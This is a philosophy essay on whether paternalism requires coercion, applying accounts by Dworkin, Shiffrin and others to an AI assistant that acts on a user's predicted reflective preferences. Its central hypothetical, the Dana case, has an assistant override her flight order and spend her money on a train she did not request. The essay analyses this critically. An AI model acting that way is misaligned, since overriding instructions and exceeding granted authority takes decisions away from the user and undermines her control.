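# Non-coercive paternalism: substituting judgment without restricting liberty

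## The question, and an example to test the answers

Paternalism is, roughly, acting for another person's good without leaving the matter to her. Governments do it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, forbid swimming at beaches without lifeguards or require workers to pay into a pension. Private people do it too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin mentions a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife, and a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when in fact he died horribly.

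Few people are for or against all paternalism. In her survey *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Jessica Begon observes that many people who resent interference in their own lives also want the state to ban the sale of heroin and refuse to enforce slavery contracts. Philosophers therefore spend much of their effort on two prior questions: what paternalism is, and what might be wrong with it. A common view is that paternalism amounts to treating an adult like a child, as if she could not run her own life.

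On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y if three conditions hold: the act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good. He finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. For example, a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves her share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in her interest. She had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to name a liberty she has lost. The second condition covers more than acting against someone's refusal, since a person who does not know what is going on neither consents nor refuses.

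Cases like the inheritance raise the possibility of non-coercive paternalism, which uses no force or threat and removes no option. The best-known candidates are nudges, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler brought into policy debates in 2003. A nudge changes how options appear without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol its staff in a savings plan and let them leave. Sunstein and Thaler call this approach libertarian paternalism. Dworkin thinks they stretch the word "paternalism" too far. A warning label interferes with nobody's liberty, and in his view they could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" without losing anything important.

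An AI assistant that blocks nothing is a harder case than either of these. The cafeteria manager arranges the food but leaves the customer to pick her lunch, whereas an assistant with access to a user's accounts can make the choice itself, then tell her and let her undo it. The assistant hasn't removed any of her options or lied to her. The usual complaint that paternalists push their own idea of a good life onto other people doesn't fit very well either, because the assistant may be working from the best available estimate of what she herself would want. Yet she may have asked for one thing and received another. Philosophers including Seana Shiffrin, Jonathan Quong and Daniel Groll hold that paternalism can occur without force or the loss of any option, though they disagree about whether the problem is whose decision it was, a low opinion of her judgment, or the weight given to her say.

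### What a person would want on reflection

A person's idealized preferences are the preferences she would have under improved conditions, such as full information, sound reasoning and time to reflect. Extrapolation means working them out from her actual words, choices and circumstances. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred wants box A in the sense that he has chosen it, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. He then lists things a helper might do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that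 he learns to choose more carefully. Most of these would get Fred his diamond, but they differ a good deal in how much of the choice they leave to him.

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, was asking what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people, a much larger problem than how to help Fred. He proposed humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes agree. An extrapolation can end up closer to or further from the person it starts with. At short distance, she would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance, her present self could not understand it. Where the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory,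 Yudkowsky wanted the machine to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He set a stricter limit for human beings, because he thought they were bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. A friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not simply apply that rule to machines; he thought that giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish, then grants it because he insists, was hardly better than murder.

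The same idea appears in a list that researchers still use when they ask what an AI system should be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six candidates, mainly for one person using one system. The system could follow her instructions, but taking them literally can harm her, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. It could follow her expressed intentions, meaning what she meant by her words, though these too may be irrational or misinformed. It could follow her revealed preferences, those her behaviour shows, but many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, and people act out of addiction or settle for little because they have never had more. It could follow her informed preferences and do "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". This corrects her observed preferences, but offers no protection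 if a well-informed, clear-headed person wants something cruel or self-destructive. It could serve her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her. Finally, it could follow values and do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. Gabriel prefers this last option, partly because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with limits on what the system may do for her.

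Informed preferences are the same thing as idealized preferences. They fall awkwardly on the list between what a person says, means or does and what is good for her regardless of what she thinks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a preference can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances, and a click on a link need not reflect what the person values. An assistant that acts on informed preferences can correct for some of these problems, but it then has to decide when the person's actual words need correcting.

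### What assistants do now

Some products already act on a user's accounts without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched its personal assistants, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI calls them "agents", but "assistants" is a safer term because in law an agent is a person appointed to act for someone else. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The dot keeps working between conversations, and in late October OpenAI began testing dots that text some American users unprompted.

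On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Most of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are small household matters. A dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. It spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. CBS News's *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists travel arrangements and budgeting. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared handing work to a dot with delegating to a chief of staff.

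OpenAI controls spending more tightly. Its ChatGPT Wallet, which came out in November, lets a dot pay for things only after the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) states that every purchase requires such a check. The company expects users to delegate more over time. Access is already widening. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that American Plus subscribers were getting the Wallet and that dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager.

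### Dana and the noon train

Dana, a traveller, has an assistant that goes one step further than the Wallet by paying without asking first. She is its principal, the person it acts for. It can book travel with her money, tells her what it has done, and lets her reverse any booking free of charge. Dana could make her next journey on a dawn flight or a noon train. The assistant predicts that she would prefer the train if she were informed and rested. The case has four versions, which differ in what Dana has told the assistant.

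| Version | What Dana has told the assistant | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| A | She orders the flight. | It books the train. |
| B | Nothing yet; she has not considered the matter. | It books the train. |
| C | She orders the train. | It books the train, but only because its prediction agrees with her order. |
| D | She has told it in advance to do what she would want on reflection. | It books the train. |

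The case is deliberately favorable to the assistant. Lying is one of Dworkin's clear examples of interference, and this assistant reports everything it does. Because Dana can reverse the switch for free, the flight costs her no more money than it did before the assistant acted. Suppose too that nobody earns more from the train than from the flight, so the switch's only purpose is to serve her. Suppose also that the prediction is correct. If it were wrong, Dana would have an ordinary complaint about a bad booking, and the case wouldn't raise the harder question of whether she has any complaint about a good one.

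In version A, her order conflicts with her idealized preference. The assistant has failed her if judged by instructions, the first item on Gabriel's list, but has done what it should if judged by informed preferences, the fourth. She can still fly if she reads the message and changes the booking, but she cannot get the flight by asking for it once.

Version B contains no order to defy. Dana learns that she has a ticket before she has thought about the journey, so she resembles the person in Dworkin's second condition who neither consents nor refuses. Of the four versions, it is also the closest to how companies now advertise their assistants. OpenAI, for example, promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask".

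In version C, Dana orders the train and gets it, and her booking history would look the same if her assistant simply obeyed her. But if she had ordered the flight, she would have been in version A. Anyone who objects to version C must therefore object to how the assistant arrives at the booking, because Dana has no complaint about the booking itself.

In version D, the assistant acts on a prediction because Dana asked it to. People make similar arrangements with each other, as when someone tells a friend to ignore her if she tries to back out of a plan. Version D does not specify whether Dana also orders the flight when the time comes. If she does, her new instruction conflicts with her standing one.

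## The view that paternalism requires interference with liberty or will

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power over a competent adult against her will only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. Most later writers on paternalism shared Mill's concern with coercion, and until recently, as Hausman explains in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (2018), philosophers treated coercion or some other limit on freedom as part of what paternalism is. If they were right, non-coercive paternalism is close to a contradiction in terms, and an assistant that leaves every option open could hardly be paternalistic, though it might be presumptuous.

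Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* gives a classic definition of paternalism as, roughly, "interference with a person's liberty of action" for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. Dworkin mentioned liberty to exclude some measures that people defend or attack as paternalistic. A government that gives poor people goods instead of cash, because it doubts they would spend the cash on what they need, doesn't interfere with their liberty. A law that makes lenders disclose the true rate of interest doesn't interfere with the borrower's liberty either. Dworkin thought it would stretch a point "beyond good sense" to say that the borrower had lost the liberty to borrow in ignorance.

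His later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is wider because it also counts interference with autonomy. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, lists it alongside several others. Joel Feinberg describes paternalism as treating adults like children by forcing them to act or refrain for their own good, whatever their wishes. For Richard Arneson, paternalistic policies restrict a person's liberty solely for her own good, and against her present will or her prior commitment. David Archard says that one person behaves paternalistically towards another if he discounts her belief that his behaviour does not promote her good. This definition mentions neither force nor will, but Groll argues that it still implies acting against her will, because she is pursuing her own good and thinks his act does nothing for it.

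Groll calls this shared requirement the "contrary to will criterion". Dworkin's account fits it least well. His entry opens by describing paternalism as interference against a person's will, but his formal conditions require only a lack of consent, not a refusal.

### Why the requirement is attractive

If paternalism requires interference with a person's liberty or will, the person treated paternalistically has something definite to complain about. A motorcyclist can object that she wanted to ride without a helmet and the law stopped her. If nobody had stopped or overruled her, it would be less clear what she was objecting to.

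Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, defends this position with an everyday case. Suppose a man thinks an acquaintance should be more reserved. She knows this but stays just as friendly, without imposing, because she hopes to draw him out of his isolation. She has substituted her judgment of what is good for him for his own, yet Grill sees nothing morally wrong with it. People may be as friendly as they like, for any reason, if they do not impose on others. Grill concludes that substituting one's judgment for someone else's is objectionable only when it leads to a limit on that person's liberty.

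Grill treats condescension similarly. People often condescend to each other without being paternalistic, such as when they ridicule an unsuccessful competitor. Many liberals also object to benevolent restrictions even when the person imposing them doesn't look down on anyone. He therefore regards condescension as a separate wrong.

His argument is less decisive than it looks, because he uses "liberty" to stand for a family of values, including autonomy and self-determination. An opponent can agree that paternalism must limit liberty in this broad sense, then argue that taking over someone's decision does limit it. The argument rules out non-coercive paternalism only if liberty means something narrower, such as the range of options a person has.

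Derek Parfit made a related assumption in *On What Matters* (2011). When we help other people to "fulfill or achieve their desires or aims", he wrote, "we respect these people's autonomy, and avoid paternalism". Groll quotes the remark as a statement of the common view that a helper is not paternalistic if she does what the other person wants. This view is harder to apply when someone's desires and aims conflict, as with Yudkowsky's Fred, who desires box A but aims to get the diamond in box B.

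### Cases in which nobody loses an option

Bernard Gert and Charles Culver argued in *Paternalistic Behavior* (1976) that paternalism need not interfere with anyone's liberty of action. Suppose a doctor gives blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusions, to save his life. The doctor does not stop the patient from doing anything he is trying to do, and while he is unconscious he has no choices for her to restrict. Grill nevertheless treats this as a typical case of paternalism in the encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (2012). Anyone who defines paternalism as restricting choice must therefore either deny that the transfusion is paternalistic or stretch the meaning of "choice".

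Most defenders of the traditional view can answer by relying on will or autonomy instead. On this account, the transfusion counts as paternalistic because it goes against what the patient is known to want. Authors word this part of the definition differently. In *The Normative Core of Paternalism* (2007), Grill lists "imposition", "violation of autonomy" and "interference with choice" among the terms used, and he treats "interference" as a placeholder that each theory must fill in. The wider wording covers more cases but makes the traditional view harder to tell apart from its rivals.

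Peter de Marneffe describes a government that offers gay and lesbian people free psychotherapy to change their sexual orientation, which they are free to refuse. Its aim is to make their lives happier, and nothing else could justify the policy. De Marneffe observes that some may find the policy objectionably paternalistic if the people it is meant to help do not want it, even though it limits nobody's choices. Cornell quotes the case in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) and thinks it is clearly paternalistic and "not even a particularly fringe case".

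A defender of the traditional view could say, in line with Grill's remarks on condescension, that the policy is insulting but not paternalistic. De Marneffe's own definition, which Grill quotes, supports this answer, because under it a policy is paternalistic only if it deters people from doing something or makes it harder for them to do. Alternatively, the defender could say that the policy is against its targets' will because they do not want the government to have it. But the isolated man does not want his acquaintance's friendliness either. If "will" covers everything a person would like others to do or not do, a neighbour's kindness becomes paternalistic whenever the recipient dislikes it. The defender has to limit "will" to matters that are the person's own to decide, and then explain why a government's offer of therapy is such a matter when an acquaintance's manner is not.

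### People who have not made up their minds

The view that paternalism requires interference with a person's will has trouble with cases where the person has no will on the matter yet. Groll imagines Bob, a stroke patient who needs surgery to insert a feeding tube. If Bob understands the risks and refuses, a doctor who operates anyway acts against his will. If she operates before Bob learns that he needs the tube, she overrules no decision of his, but she surely cannot avoid the charge of paternalism by not telling him.

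In Groll's other example, Ernest is in debt, and his friend Sabina is secretly paying it off. He would be very upset if he found out, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so he has no will for her to defy. Groll thinks that Sabina still acts paternalistically, particularly if she also works to keep Ernest from finding out.

The main reply is to read "will" as what the person would say if asked. Bob would refuse the surgery and Ernest would presumably refuse the money, so in this extended sense the doctor acts against Bob's will and Sabina acts against Ernest's. Groll mentions this reply and does not claim to refute it, but he worries that it may make too many actions paternalistic. A surprise present that the recipient would have declined might be one. Groll answers that friends normally have tacit permission to give each other presents, and that a giver loses it if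 she insists on giving things her friend hates.

Dworkin's formal definition deals with the missing will more directly, since Bob and Ernest have not consented. It works well for Bob, whose doctor cuts into his body and withholds information he has a right to. But Sabina's payments leave Ernest able to do everything he could do before, and probably more, so Dworkin would still have to explain how she interferes with his liberty or autonomy.

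The reply also leaves open what we should imagine Sabina asking Ernest. He might refuse out of pride if she simply asked whether she could pay, but accept if she first showed him what the interest would cost him over ten years. The more information and calm reflection we imagine him having, the closer his answer comes to an idealized preference. Mill used this kind of reasoning for a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Mill thought that pulling him back does not interfere with his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But according to Grill's entry, if hypothetical consent counted whenever someone failed to foresee all the consequences of an action, it would permit far more interference than Mill would have accepted.

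### Getting what one wants by luck

Groll changes the story so that Ernest desperately wants Sabina to pay his debts but has not got around to asking. She pays them without considering whether he wants her to, so her act matches his will only by accident.

A defender of the contrary-to-will criterion might answer that Ernest wants Sabina to pay only if he has given permission, so she has gone against his will. Groll blocks this answer by adding that Ernest is embarrassed and really wants Sabina to make the problem go away without consulting him or considering his wishes. She does so, but Groll still thinks she shows a paternalistic attitude, and the criterion cannot explain why.

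This objection is weaker than the one about missing wills. Groll concedes that some people will see only a paternalistic intention here, not actual paternalism, and he says that neither objection is a knock-down argument. Defenders of the traditional view can build on that concession by arguing that Ernest got what he wanted in the way he wanted it, so he has no complaint about how Sabina treated him, whatever he might think of her character. Groll believes the deeper problem lies in cases where someone follows a person's will for the right person's sake but does not treat her decision as final.

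### Steering people while leaving them free

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and Thaler call it a misconception that paternalism always involves coercion. They count nudges as paternalistic, even though people remain free to choose otherwise, because the planner deliberately tries to move people in directions that will improve their welfare, rather than merely trying to predict what they would choose.

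Cornell points out that this position keeps half of the traditional view. Sunstein and Thaler change the definition of paternalism but still assume that coercion is what makes it objectionable, so they expect the libertarian kind to be acceptable. Someone who holds the traditional view could therefore agree with them about nearly every policy and disagree only about whether to call it paternalistic.

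The name "paternalism" matters if it is supposed to pick out something that needs defending. Thaler later wrote that giving a stranger accurate directions to the subway is paternalistic in his sense. Hausman objects that this definition makes it mysterious why anyone would have qualms about paternalism. He also objects that Thaler ties the word to helping people reach their own goals, which excludes the doctor who rejects a Jehovah's Witness's goals to save the patient's life. Grill agrees with Dworkin that a nudge that does not interfere is benevolence rather than paternalism. He adds in his encyclopedia entry that a nudge that imposes burdens moves towards ordinary paternalism, since there is no clear line between making an option burdensome and preventing it.

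### What the view implies for Dana

In version A, Dana orders the flight and her assistant books the train. Whether the traditional view counts this as paternalism depends on whether it rests on liberty or will. Dana can still take the flight at no extra cost, so if liberty means having options, she has lost none. But the assistant has acted against her will. The assistant might reply that she would choose the train if she were informed and rested. However, the appeal to what someone would say if asked was meant for people like Bob and Ernest, who had not said anything. Dana has said what she wants, and a defender who replaced her actual answer with an imagined one would give up the complaint that made the view attractive.

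Version B resembles Ernest's case, because the assistant books the train before Dana has considered the journey. It also resembles automatic enrolment in a savings plan, except that an employer has to choose some default, whereas the assistant could ask. If the test is what Dana would say, the assistant needs to know more than whether she prefers the train to a flight. She might prefer the train and still want to book it herself, or she might be glad, like the embarrassed Ernest, that somebody dealt with it without consulting her.

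In version C, the assistant books the train Dana ordered, but only because its prediction matches her order. On the traditional view, this is not paternalism, because she has the ticket she wanted and nobody has overruled her. That conclusion will satisfy anyone who thinks paternalism must be something done to a person, but not those who think it matters that her order played no part.

In version D, Dana has told the assistant in advance to do what she would want on reflection, so it has her consent. Dworkin's essay compares such arrangements to Odysseus's order that his men tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. They may refuse to untie him because he wanted to guard against changing his mind. Dana's instruction is less explicit. If she later orders the flight, she may be acting on an impulse she wanted the assistant to resist, or she may be withdrawing her permission,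 as a client normally can with a hired financial manager. Unless she said that later orders should not count, the second reading seems safer, and booking the train would then be the same as in version A.

### Whether spending her money is itself an interference

The traditional view can reach a firmer verdict on versions A and B because the assistant pays with Dana's money, whereas Dworkin's government hands out goods it has paid for and Sabina uses her own savings. Grill's entry suggests that interference could mean affecting matters under a person's legitimate control without her consent, and Dana's bank balance is an obvious example. If she gave the assistant access only to make the bookings she asks for, it has exceeded its authority, however the law of agency would treat the case.

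The free refund makes this less serious, but not obviously harmless. Dana has to read the message and reverse the booking, and until she does, her money is tied up in a ticket she did not order. Feinberg wrote, in a line that Begon quotes, that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". One can accept this and still think that a small interference needs only a small justification.

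If the friend in version B buys Dana a train ticket with his own money, he has given her a present, and most of the objection disappears. But if Dana's employer covers the fare in version A and she orders the flight, she can still complain that the assistant replaced her decision. The unauthorized spending therefore explains much of what is wrong in version B but not all of what is wrong in version A. To explain the rest, the traditional view has to say that the choice between flight and train was Dana's to make, even when none of her money is at stake and she can still change the booking. It then needs an account of which matters are a person's own to decide, and Grill's entry calls that "largely an unsolved puzzle".

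## Shiffrin: taking over a decision that belongs to someone else

Seana Shiffrin's article *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) defends a rule of contract law that lets courts decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts, such as loans at abusive interest rates. Critics call the rule paternalistic because it protects people from bargains they agreed to. Shiffrin addresses the hardest cases, in which the people who signed were responsible, well informed and acting voluntarily.

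Spector (2006) points out in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* that definitions of paternalism that require coercion fit this dispute badly. A judge who declines to enforce a loan is refusing to use the state's force on the lender's behalf, not forcing anyone to do anything. Shiffrin's definition covers omissions as well as actions, so a court's refusal can be paternalistic, though she argues that it need not be.

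For Shiffrin, whether a refusal to help is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Suppose two people ask a third to help with a deal that exploits one of them. The third might refuse because she wants no part in exploitation, which Shiffrin calls a self-regarding reason because it concerns the refuser's own conduct. Or she might think she would do nothing wrong by helping, since the exploited person consents, but refuse anyway to protect him. An onlooker could not tell the refusals apart, but Shiffrin regards only the protective one as paternalistic. Similarly, I can refuse to buy a smoker cigarettes because I should not contribute to his addiction, even if I know someone else will buy them. Shiffrin thinks courts can refuse to enforce unfair contracts for this kind of self-regarding reason.

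Spector doubts that this defence of the rule works. If the exploited person's consent can clear a helper of responsibility, as Shiffrin allows in the protective case, it might also clear the judge, who would then have no self-regarding reason to refuse. Even if this objection to Shiffrin's defence of the courts succeeds, her definition of paternalism could still be right.

### The definition

On Shiffrin's definition, which Cornell quotes in full, one person treats another paternalistically if what she does, or fails to do, meets four conditions:

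- She aims to affect the other person or that person's sphere of legitimate agency, or aims to avoid affecting them.
- She substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other person's.
- Her behaviour is directed at the other person's own interests, or at matters that legitimately lie within that person's control.
- She acts on the grounds that her own judgment or agency is, or is likely to be, superior in some respect.

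The condition about aims excludes accidents. If a software fault put Dana on the train, she would have a complaint, but not about paternalism.

The words "or agency" matter because people can fail to do what they have sensibly decided to do. Suppose a smoker and her friend agree that she should stop, and the friend hides her cigarettes without permission. The friend trusts her judgment but not her willpower. Shiffrin still counts this as paternalism, because the friend has taken over the job of carrying out the smoker's decision.

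Shiffrin departs furthest from other writers in her third condition. It covers a person's interests and anything else within that person's sphere of control, whether or not it affects their welfare.

The belief in one's own superiority can be modest. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, notes that someone might think herself better than a friend at handling money but not at choosing food, and so be tempted to interfere only with the friend's finances. She need not think the friend is childish or incompetent. Shiffrin does, however, restrict paternalism to the treatment of competent adults. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, gives the example of a father who stops his ten-year-old from going to a very loud concert. For Shiffrin this is not paternalism, though many people would call it justified paternalism.

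Shiffrin also allows for persuasion. Someone who gives a friend reasons to change her mind leaves the decision with her, even if he is sure he knows better. George Tsai argues that even this can be wrong if he offers the reasons before she has had a chance to think for herself. Begon considers this consistent with Shiffrin's account, because Tsai's persuader also acts out of distrust.

### What her cases show

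Each of Shiffrin's examples of paternalism lacks something that other definitions treat as essential. In one, I refuse to help a friend build some shelves because I think learning carpentry would be good for him and doubt he will learn unless I push him. Shiffrin counts this as paternalistic, even though I have not coerced him and he has no right to my help. My refusal would not be paternalistic if I had refused because I was busy.

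In another example, a person says she would rather not have certain options, perhaps because too much choice overwhelms her or she fears giving in to temptation. Someone else provides them anyway, thinking that being tested will improve her character. She now has more liberty, so a loss of liberty cannot be what makes this paternalistic.

Two further cases concern whether paternalism must aim at the affected person's welfare. A park ranger stops a climber from attempting a difficult route in order to protect the climber's spouse, who would be grief-stricken if he died, rather than the climber himself. At a conference, one participant interrupts another's question and asks it himself because he thinks he can put it better. He may not be trying to benefit anyone. Shiffrin thinks the climber and the original questioner both suffer the insult typical of paternalism, because someone else has taken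 charge of a matter that was theirs.

According to Begon, few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about the ranger and the conference. Someone can easily agree that the interruption is insulting and still keep the word "paternalism" for acts meant to benefit the person they affect. Cornell rejects Shiffrin's focus on motive but agrees with her that paternalism need not aim at the person's good. This disagreement doesn't affect Dana's case, since the assistant switches her booking only to serve her. But the conference case suggests that she could object to losing a decision whether or not she objects to someone looking after her welfare.

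### The £50 loan

Jonathan Quong, whose own account of paternalism centers on a low opinion of someone's competence, argues that Shiffrin's appeal to a person's sphere of control excludes too many cases. Suppose Quong refuses to lend a friend £50 because he fears the friend will spend it on heroin. This looks paternalistic, but the £50 is Quong's, so whether to lend it is within his own control. He concludes that Shiffrin cannot call the refusal paternalistic.

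Begon replies that Quong is wrong to focus on his ownership of the money. He withholds it to influence what his friend does to his own body, which is for the friend to decide. Shiffrin's definition concerns what the behaviour is directed at, so whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on Quong's reason. If he kept the money because he did not want to pay for heroin, his refusal would be self-regarding, like the refusal to buy cigarettes.

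Begon's reply works against Quong, but it makes Shiffrin's account much broader. Grill's friendly acquaintance, who hopes to draw a reserved man out of his isolation, also uses her own manner to influence something of his. If refusing the loan in Quong's example is paternalistic, her friendliness seems to be too. Shiffrin might answer that the acquaintance only offers company and leaves the man to decide how to respond. But the friend who wants £50 can also decide what to do next, and could ask someone else. Either mild influence counts as substitution, or the loan and perhaps the shelves are less clear cases than they first appear.

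Groll discusses a similar example. Fatima is losing her hearing but wants to go to a concert without earplugs, and can get there only in her friend Rob's car. Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. He violates none of her property rights, but Groll thinks he may violate a more basic right, which competent adults have, that nobody else act only, or overridingly, for their good without authorization. The authorization can be tacit, as it is for presents between friends. This right explains why it might be wrong to use one's own car keys or money for someone's good. Groll's account requires deciding what people have implicitly authorized instead of which matters are private, and that question is hardly easier for an assistant that anticipates its user's wishes.

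### Speed limits and good excuses

Peter de Marneffe objects that substituting judgment is nothing special. When a government sets a speed limit, it puts its own judgment about how fast to drive in place of each driver's, largely to protect other people, and few drivers feel insulted. Even when a government protects people from themselves, it may think only that they make the kinds of mistakes everyone makes, not that they are stupid.

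Shiffrin can answer the example by appealing to the sphere of control. Drivers don't have sole authority over how fast they drive on a public road, because they can kill other people. With this reply, Shiffrin would concede that substituting judgment is not objectionable in itself and that whether it is objectionable depends on whose decision it was.

Shiffrin's view also suggests an answer to the point about ordinary mistakes. She writes, in a passage Cornell quotes, that a paternalist may fail to respect someone's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or "the propriety of the agent's exerting control" over what is hers. A paternalist can fail in this last way without having a low opinion of anyone's abilities. LSE's *Identity Threat* describes Tina, who thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, and acts on that belief. Ursula may agree that Tina is the better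 judge but deny that this entitles Tina to guide her choice. Cholbi likewise treats the intrusion as basic and the insult as its consequence.

De Marneffe's other objection is that a test of motive makes policies too easy to defend. Philosophers who dislike paternalism often look for a good non-paternalistic justification for laws they want to keep, as Shiffrin does for the rule on unfair contracts. But if only motive matters, even a weak justification is enough, as long as someone could act on it. And a good justification doesn't show that a policy is non-paternalistic if the government actually adopted it for another reason.

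Shiffrin could reply that she set out to show only that courts can apply the rule without paternalism, not that every judge does. The objection still has force, because two judges could refuse to enforce the same loan in the same words while only one of them treats the borrower paternalistically. This makes it hard for a borrower to know whether to object to the rule itself.

### The missing boundary

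Shiffrin acknowledges that a full account of paternalism needs an account of autonomy rights, meaning the matters over which a person has authority simply because she is an agent, but she does not supply one. This is a serious gap, since her answers to Quong and de Marneffe both rely on the boundary of these rights. Her view also risks being circular. If a decision counts as Dana's only because it would be wrong for others to take it over, then the fact that it is hers cannot explain why taking it over is wrong. For a related reason, Gerald Dworkin, whom Groll quotes, prefers to define paternalism without moral terms unless that proves impossible.

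Spector shows that whether a judge's intervention in a contract is paternalistic depends on whether the contract falls within the state's sphere or the parties'. If private contracts fell within the state's own sphere, judges could defend any intervention as a way to avoid taking part in a wrong, and no intervention would be paternalistic. If contracts belong to the parties, a judge can still refuse to help enforce one, because she controls her own help, but she cannot defend rewriting the price as a decision about her own conduct.

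The same contrast applies to assistants. If an assistant declined to book the dawn flight, Dana could book it herself or stay at home. (The refusal could still be paternalistic, like the one about the shelves, if the assistant refused for her own good.) The assistant in version A also makes a different booking in her name, much as the judge who rewrites the price makes a different contract. Dana's case does not need a precise boundary, because the journey, money and sleep are hers and almost any account would leave the choice to her.

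### Whose judgment replaces Dana's?

The assistant has no transport preferences of its own and acts on Dana's idealized preference. Under Shiffrin's definition, paternalism requires one party's judgment to replace another's, and it is not obvious that anyone's judgment but Dana's is involved.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe applies Shiffrin's condition to this kind of case. If a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken, the doctor replaces the patient's values with other people's. If the doctor instead appeals to the patient's true or ideal self, the doctor replaces her current judgment with the one she would make under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism. He still classifies it as paternalism, but thinks it is easier to justify because it protects what the patient really values.

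One could go further and deny that it is paternalism at all. On this view, the assistant is like an executor, who uses a good deal of judgment to carry out the wishes of the person who made the will. If Dana had hated trains, the assistant would have booked the flight. Its choice changes with her values, as we would expect if the judgment were hers.

But the assistant acts on its estimate of what Dana would judge, not on a judgment she has made. That estimate required a choice of conditions, here "informed and rested" rather than, say, "informed and in her usual hurry". If other reasonable conditions gave a different answer, Dana's values alone could not determine which conditions to use. The assistant also had to weigh the evidence about her and decide that it was time to book rather than ask. Even if its prediction is correct, these decisions still had to be made.

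An example from Ben-Moshe shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Mr. R. is paralysed in a riding accident and, a few days later, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition. An intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks the trauma has left him not himself. She takes her standard from Mr. R.'s own words, but she decides that his old words outweigh his new ones. Ben-Moshe adds that a person's true self, which is mostly evident from her past, can differ from her ideal self, the more coherent or imaginative person she could become. Someone who acts on a patient's behalf without asking her has to choose which of these selves to follow.

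All help involves some interpretation, as a defender of the assistant might point out. Even an obedient assistant has to guess whether Dana wants an aisle seat, and it doesn't take over her decision by guessing. But that guess helps to carry out her order, whereas the prediction in version A determines whether the assistant carries it out at all.

The case of the hidden cigarettes gives a further reason to think that Shiffrin's definition covers the assistant. The smoker agrees that she should stop, so the friend applies a standard she already accepts, and Shiffrin still calls it paternalism. It would be odd if the assistant could avoid the charge by appealing to a judgment that Dana has not made. Cholbi draws the same conclusion about accounts of this type, arguing that a paternalist breaks the usual connection between what a person judges and what she does, and can do so even by pursuing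 things she would pursue herself if she were more reflective or better informed. So even if the judgment is in some sense Dana's, the assistant has substituted its agency for hers.

The assistant may still have wronged Dana less than if it had imposed its own values. For Ben-Moshe, paternalism of this kind is easiest to justify when the person could come to recognize the authority of her ideal self by deliberating. Dana probably could, and a sentence about how little she would sleep before a dawn flight might be enough. But then the assistant could have sent her that sentence before it booked anything. By contrast, Mr. R. may need weeks to recover from the shock, and his doctors cannot reverse his death. Waiting for Dana's answer would do almost no harm, so if she would agree easily, that is a better reason to ask her than to go ahead without asking.

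### Verdicts on the four versions

Shiffrin's definition faces a separate difficulty, because an assistant may not be able to have beliefs or motives. For now, we can assume it is enough that the assistant is built to treat its prediction as a better guide than what Dana says or would say.

On Shiffrin's account, Version A is clearly paternalistic. The assistant replaces Dana's order on a matter that is hers to decide, because it treats its own estimate as more reliable than hers. If it had told her that the noon train would let her sleep and asked whether she still wanted the flight, it would have been persuading her.

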